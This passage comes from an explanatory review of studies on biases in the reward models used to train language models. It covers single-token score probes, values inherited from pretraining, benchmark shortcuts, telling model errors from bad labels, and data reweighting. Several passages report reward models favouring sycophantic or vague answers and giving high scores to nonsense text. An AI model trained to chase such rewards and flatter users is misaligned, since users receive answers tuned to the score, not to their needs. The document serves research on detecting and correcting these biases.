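Tests like these find only what researchers think to look for. The explainer from He and colleagues avoids a fixed list by proposing its own features. Christian and colleagues searched more exhaustively by having ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

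Two reward models from the same developer scored tokens quite differently. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder", the realization that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own. It gave its lowest scores to words for rape and murder, "Hitler" and slurs. The one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code, but the second-lowest was "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear too often in the rejected responses of safety datasets.

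More common words also tended to score higher, though how common a word is has no obvious connection with quality. After controlling for how positive each word is, this effect was statistically significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt and in eight for a prompt about the worst thing ever.

To compare the scores with human preferences, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29 between the reward models' rankings and the human ranking, and 0.55 between the models' own rankings. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320, and one model ranked "Sports bra" first. "Black people" ranked about 200th with people and 6,591st with the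 models.

Website visitors aren't a representative sample, and they answered a different question, with pictures. But that alone can't easily explain differences of thousands of places in rank, and the low correlation between the models shows that the models can't all be right.

A one-token answer can reveal an extreme score that no benchmark covers, but it is weak evidence of how a word affects the score of a full response. Reward models learn mostly from whole answers, so a single word is unusual input. A low score for "homosexuals" as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever doesn't establish that an answer about gay couples and adoption would also score low. Researchers could test this by rewriting full answers to change only the group mentioned and comparing the scores.

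There are too many possible longer answers to score them all, so Christian and colleagues started from a filler string and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the score, using the model's gradients to choose the swaps. For the Gemma-based model, this produced a three-token answer, a formatting mark followed by "LIFE.", that scored almost 5 points higher than the best single token. Longer results were often ungrammatical and full of emoji. These results support the single-token findings only loosely, but they show that text no person would consider a good answer can get very high scores.

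They also report that the best answers to the "worst thing" prompt scored lower than the best answers to the "greatest thing" prompt, and suggest that reward models give lower scores to negative words. Because these answers are to different prompts, a prompt offset could explain the difference just as well.

### Preferences inherited from the starting model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" is systematic. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the search with 54 prompts and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing.

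The original language models already differ in this way. If a developer trained Gemma until it behaved like Llama, the reward that would produce this change is, up to a prompt offset and a scale factor, the difference in the log probabilities the two models assign to each answer. This implicit reward is unreliable for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian, Thompson and colleagues weight it by the average probability:

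$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under Gemma and Llama. If they are 0.1 and 0.3, the weighted log difference is 0.22. If they are one in a billion and one in a million, the unweighted log difference is 6.9, but the weighted one is almost zero. Among about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest weighted value and "Love" the second lowest.

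Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested whether preference training removes the difference by training pairs of reward models, one from Gemma and one from Llama, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With another dataset, the two became close after roughly 100,000 preference pairs, but both still differed from reward models based on Qwen, a third family of language models. Two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differ strongly, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the language model's original abilities.

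Whether love is greater than freedom has no correct answer. But the human choices were the same for both models in each experiment, so they can't explain any difference between the models. Apparently, preference data leaves more than the prompt offset undetermined, and the starting model determines the rest.

### Shortcuts in a benchmark's data

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) introduces a tool that searches labeled text directly for superficial patterns. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false, such as "contains more than five list items". The tool runs each program on all the examples and keeps the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

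It measures the association with an odds ratio. Suppose responses with a pattern are chosen 80 times and rejected 20 times, while those without it are chosen 40 times and rejected 80 times. The odds of being chosen are 4 with the pattern and 0.5 without it, so the odds ratio is 8.

On RewardBench 2, the tool found that length and formatting were associated with rejected responses in Focus, the category that tests for off-topic answers. In the safety category, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. The tool also linked math to a teacherly opening, factuality to Markdown headers, and Ties to length. None of 95 candidate patterns passed for precise instructions.

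These patterns are properties of the benchmark. Ravuru and Srivastava describe them as known reward-model biases, but they didn't test any reward model in this part of the study, so the data can't show whether a given model relies on them. The refusal pattern may not be spurious here, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

Their experiments on ordinary classifiers show that a pattern can be strong in the data without reliably affecting the model's predictions. In these experiments, the tool adds a step where a language model edits the pattern out and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction changes. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either of two classifiers, and none of the 13 patterns tested on film-review classifiers had a significant effect. For a reward model, the findings are best used as a list of features to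 test, and as a warning that a high score in the safety category may partly result from the model scoring apologies highly.

### Telling a model error from a bad label

When a score contradicts a human choice, the reward model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or people may disagree about which response is better. Even a calibrated model will contradict some human choices. Among 1,000 pairs with a score gap of 2, people should prefer the lower-scoring response about 120 times. Only a count well above that suggests a problem with the model.

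Wrong labels are also more common among contradictions than in the dataset as a whole. Suppose 10 percent of labels are wrong, the reward model orders 85 percent of pairs correctly, and the two kinds of error are independent. The model then contradicts a correct label in 13.5 percent of pairs ($0.9 \times 0.15$) and a wrong label in 8.5 percent ($0.1 \times 0.85$). Almost two in five contradictions therefore involve a wrong label.

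Revel and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In the pairs that stayed misordered after training, GPT-4 Turbo sided with the reward model about two thirds of the time when it had a preference. But it saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 percent of all pairs, and the researchers also found the responses often indistinguishable when they read them. They acknowledge that either noisy human choices or an inaccurate reward model could explain errors on such pairs.

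A language model is also a poor judge of where scores and human preferences disagree, because it may share the reward model's biases. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored vague responses more than people did. The models also preferred sycophantic responses in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people preferred them in about 50 percent.

The more reliable method is to collect new human judgments of the contradictory pairs, without showing annotators the original label or the scores, and to ask some annotators again later.

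| New judgments | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Most people agree with the original label | The reward model is wrong |
| Most people agree with the reward model | The label is wrong |
| People split, and repeat their choices later | People really disagree |
| People split, and their choices change | Many have no stable preference |

When people split evenly between two responses, the reward model can rank either one higher without being wrong, but a large score gap is still an error because it predicts a clear majority. People's disagreement may also follow differences between groups. If beginners prefer one answer to a career question and managers prefer the other, averaging their choices hides a preference that a developer might want to respect.

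Finding these disagreements reliably takes more than a few annotators per pair. If 70 percent of people prefer one response, the majority among three annotators will favor the other one 22 percent of the time. The risk falls to 10 percent with nine annotators and about 2 percent with 25. Bharadwaj and colleagues used three, so some of their 39.4 percent disagreement must come from annotator majorities that didn't match what most people prefer. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since it wouldn't make disagreement so much more frequent over jargon and vagueness than over lists.

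### Changing the training data

Developers who find that the reward model is at fault usually change its training data. Like He and colleagues, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add a feature to rejected responses and trained the reward model further on the resulting pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Before this training, the reward models had not favored those last two features more than people did, so training against them overcorrected.

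*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) kept the original pairs and changed how much each one counts. Its target was RM-Bench, in which every response has a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown. The correct response has a more elaborate style than the wrong one in the Easy part, the same style in the Normal part and a less elaborate style in the Hard part. A model that relies on style therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

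The method first estimates how each training pair affects each part of the benchmark. Wang, Donoway and Murfet sample many slightly altered versions of the trained reward model and record their losses. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss $\phi$ to a training pair is

$$\chi = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell - L\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the altered versions. If versions that do better on a certain pair also tend to do better on Hard, the covariance is positive and $\chi$ is negative. Giving that pair more weight should then lower the Hard loss.

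The researchers next aim to lower the loss on Hard and raise it on Easy. They use the susceptibilities of all the pairs to calculate weights that should produce this change, then train a new reward model with those weights. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs, each starting from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The version with fifteen targets sets separate goals for five kinds of prompt.

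| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. A loss on Easy is expected, because a model that ignores style no longer benefits from it. But accuracy on Normal barely changed, so the new model relies less on style without judging content any better. The same benchmark supplied the targets and measured the result, so RewardBench 2 is a more independent test. Accuracy there fell in both versions.

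The method lets a developer look up which training pairs gained or lost weight. When the version with three targets did badly on harmless requests that deserve an answer, Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the problem to a small class of pairs and confirmed this by experiment. The weights also worked for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly for a Llama model, which suggests that they reflect something about the data as well as the model that produced them.

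### Reward bias substitution

Removing one bias may strengthen others. Fein and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lamparth and colleagues for the claim that correcting a single feature tends to redirect a bias rather than remove it, because spurious features correlate with quality and with each other.

Removing a reward model's information about length can make it reward lists more. Suppose a model adds 0.4 points for each standard deviation of length and 0.2 for each standard deviation of list formatting, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. If a developer removes all information about length and retrains the model to fit the same preferences, list formatting partly substitutes for length, and its best weight rises to $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$.

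Removing the reward for one feature can shift optimization toward others, even when the features are unrelated. Suppose quality and length each add 2 points to the score per standard deviation, and flattery adds 1. A policy that can move only a limited distance from its starting point gains most by changing the three in proportion to their weights. If that distance is one standard deviation in total, quality rises by 0.67, length by 0.67 and flattery by 0.33. Without the reward for length, quality rises by 0.89 and flattery by 0.45. The user gets more flattery but also better answers, so removing the length reward may still be worthwhile.

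The evidence from the repairs is mixed. Recent reward models' dislike of long answers and the increased disagreement over sycophancy are both cases of overcorrecting the targeted feature, which differs from the problem Lamparth and colleagues describe. The trouble with harmless requests after reweighting is closer to that problem, because a correction for style damaged something else. Fein and colleagues found that their length correction slightly improved best-of-64 selection on math problems, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent correct, but they didn't train a policy on the corrected scores. A direct test would train one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, stop both at the same distance from the starting model, and compare their answers on every known bias and on human ratings of quality.
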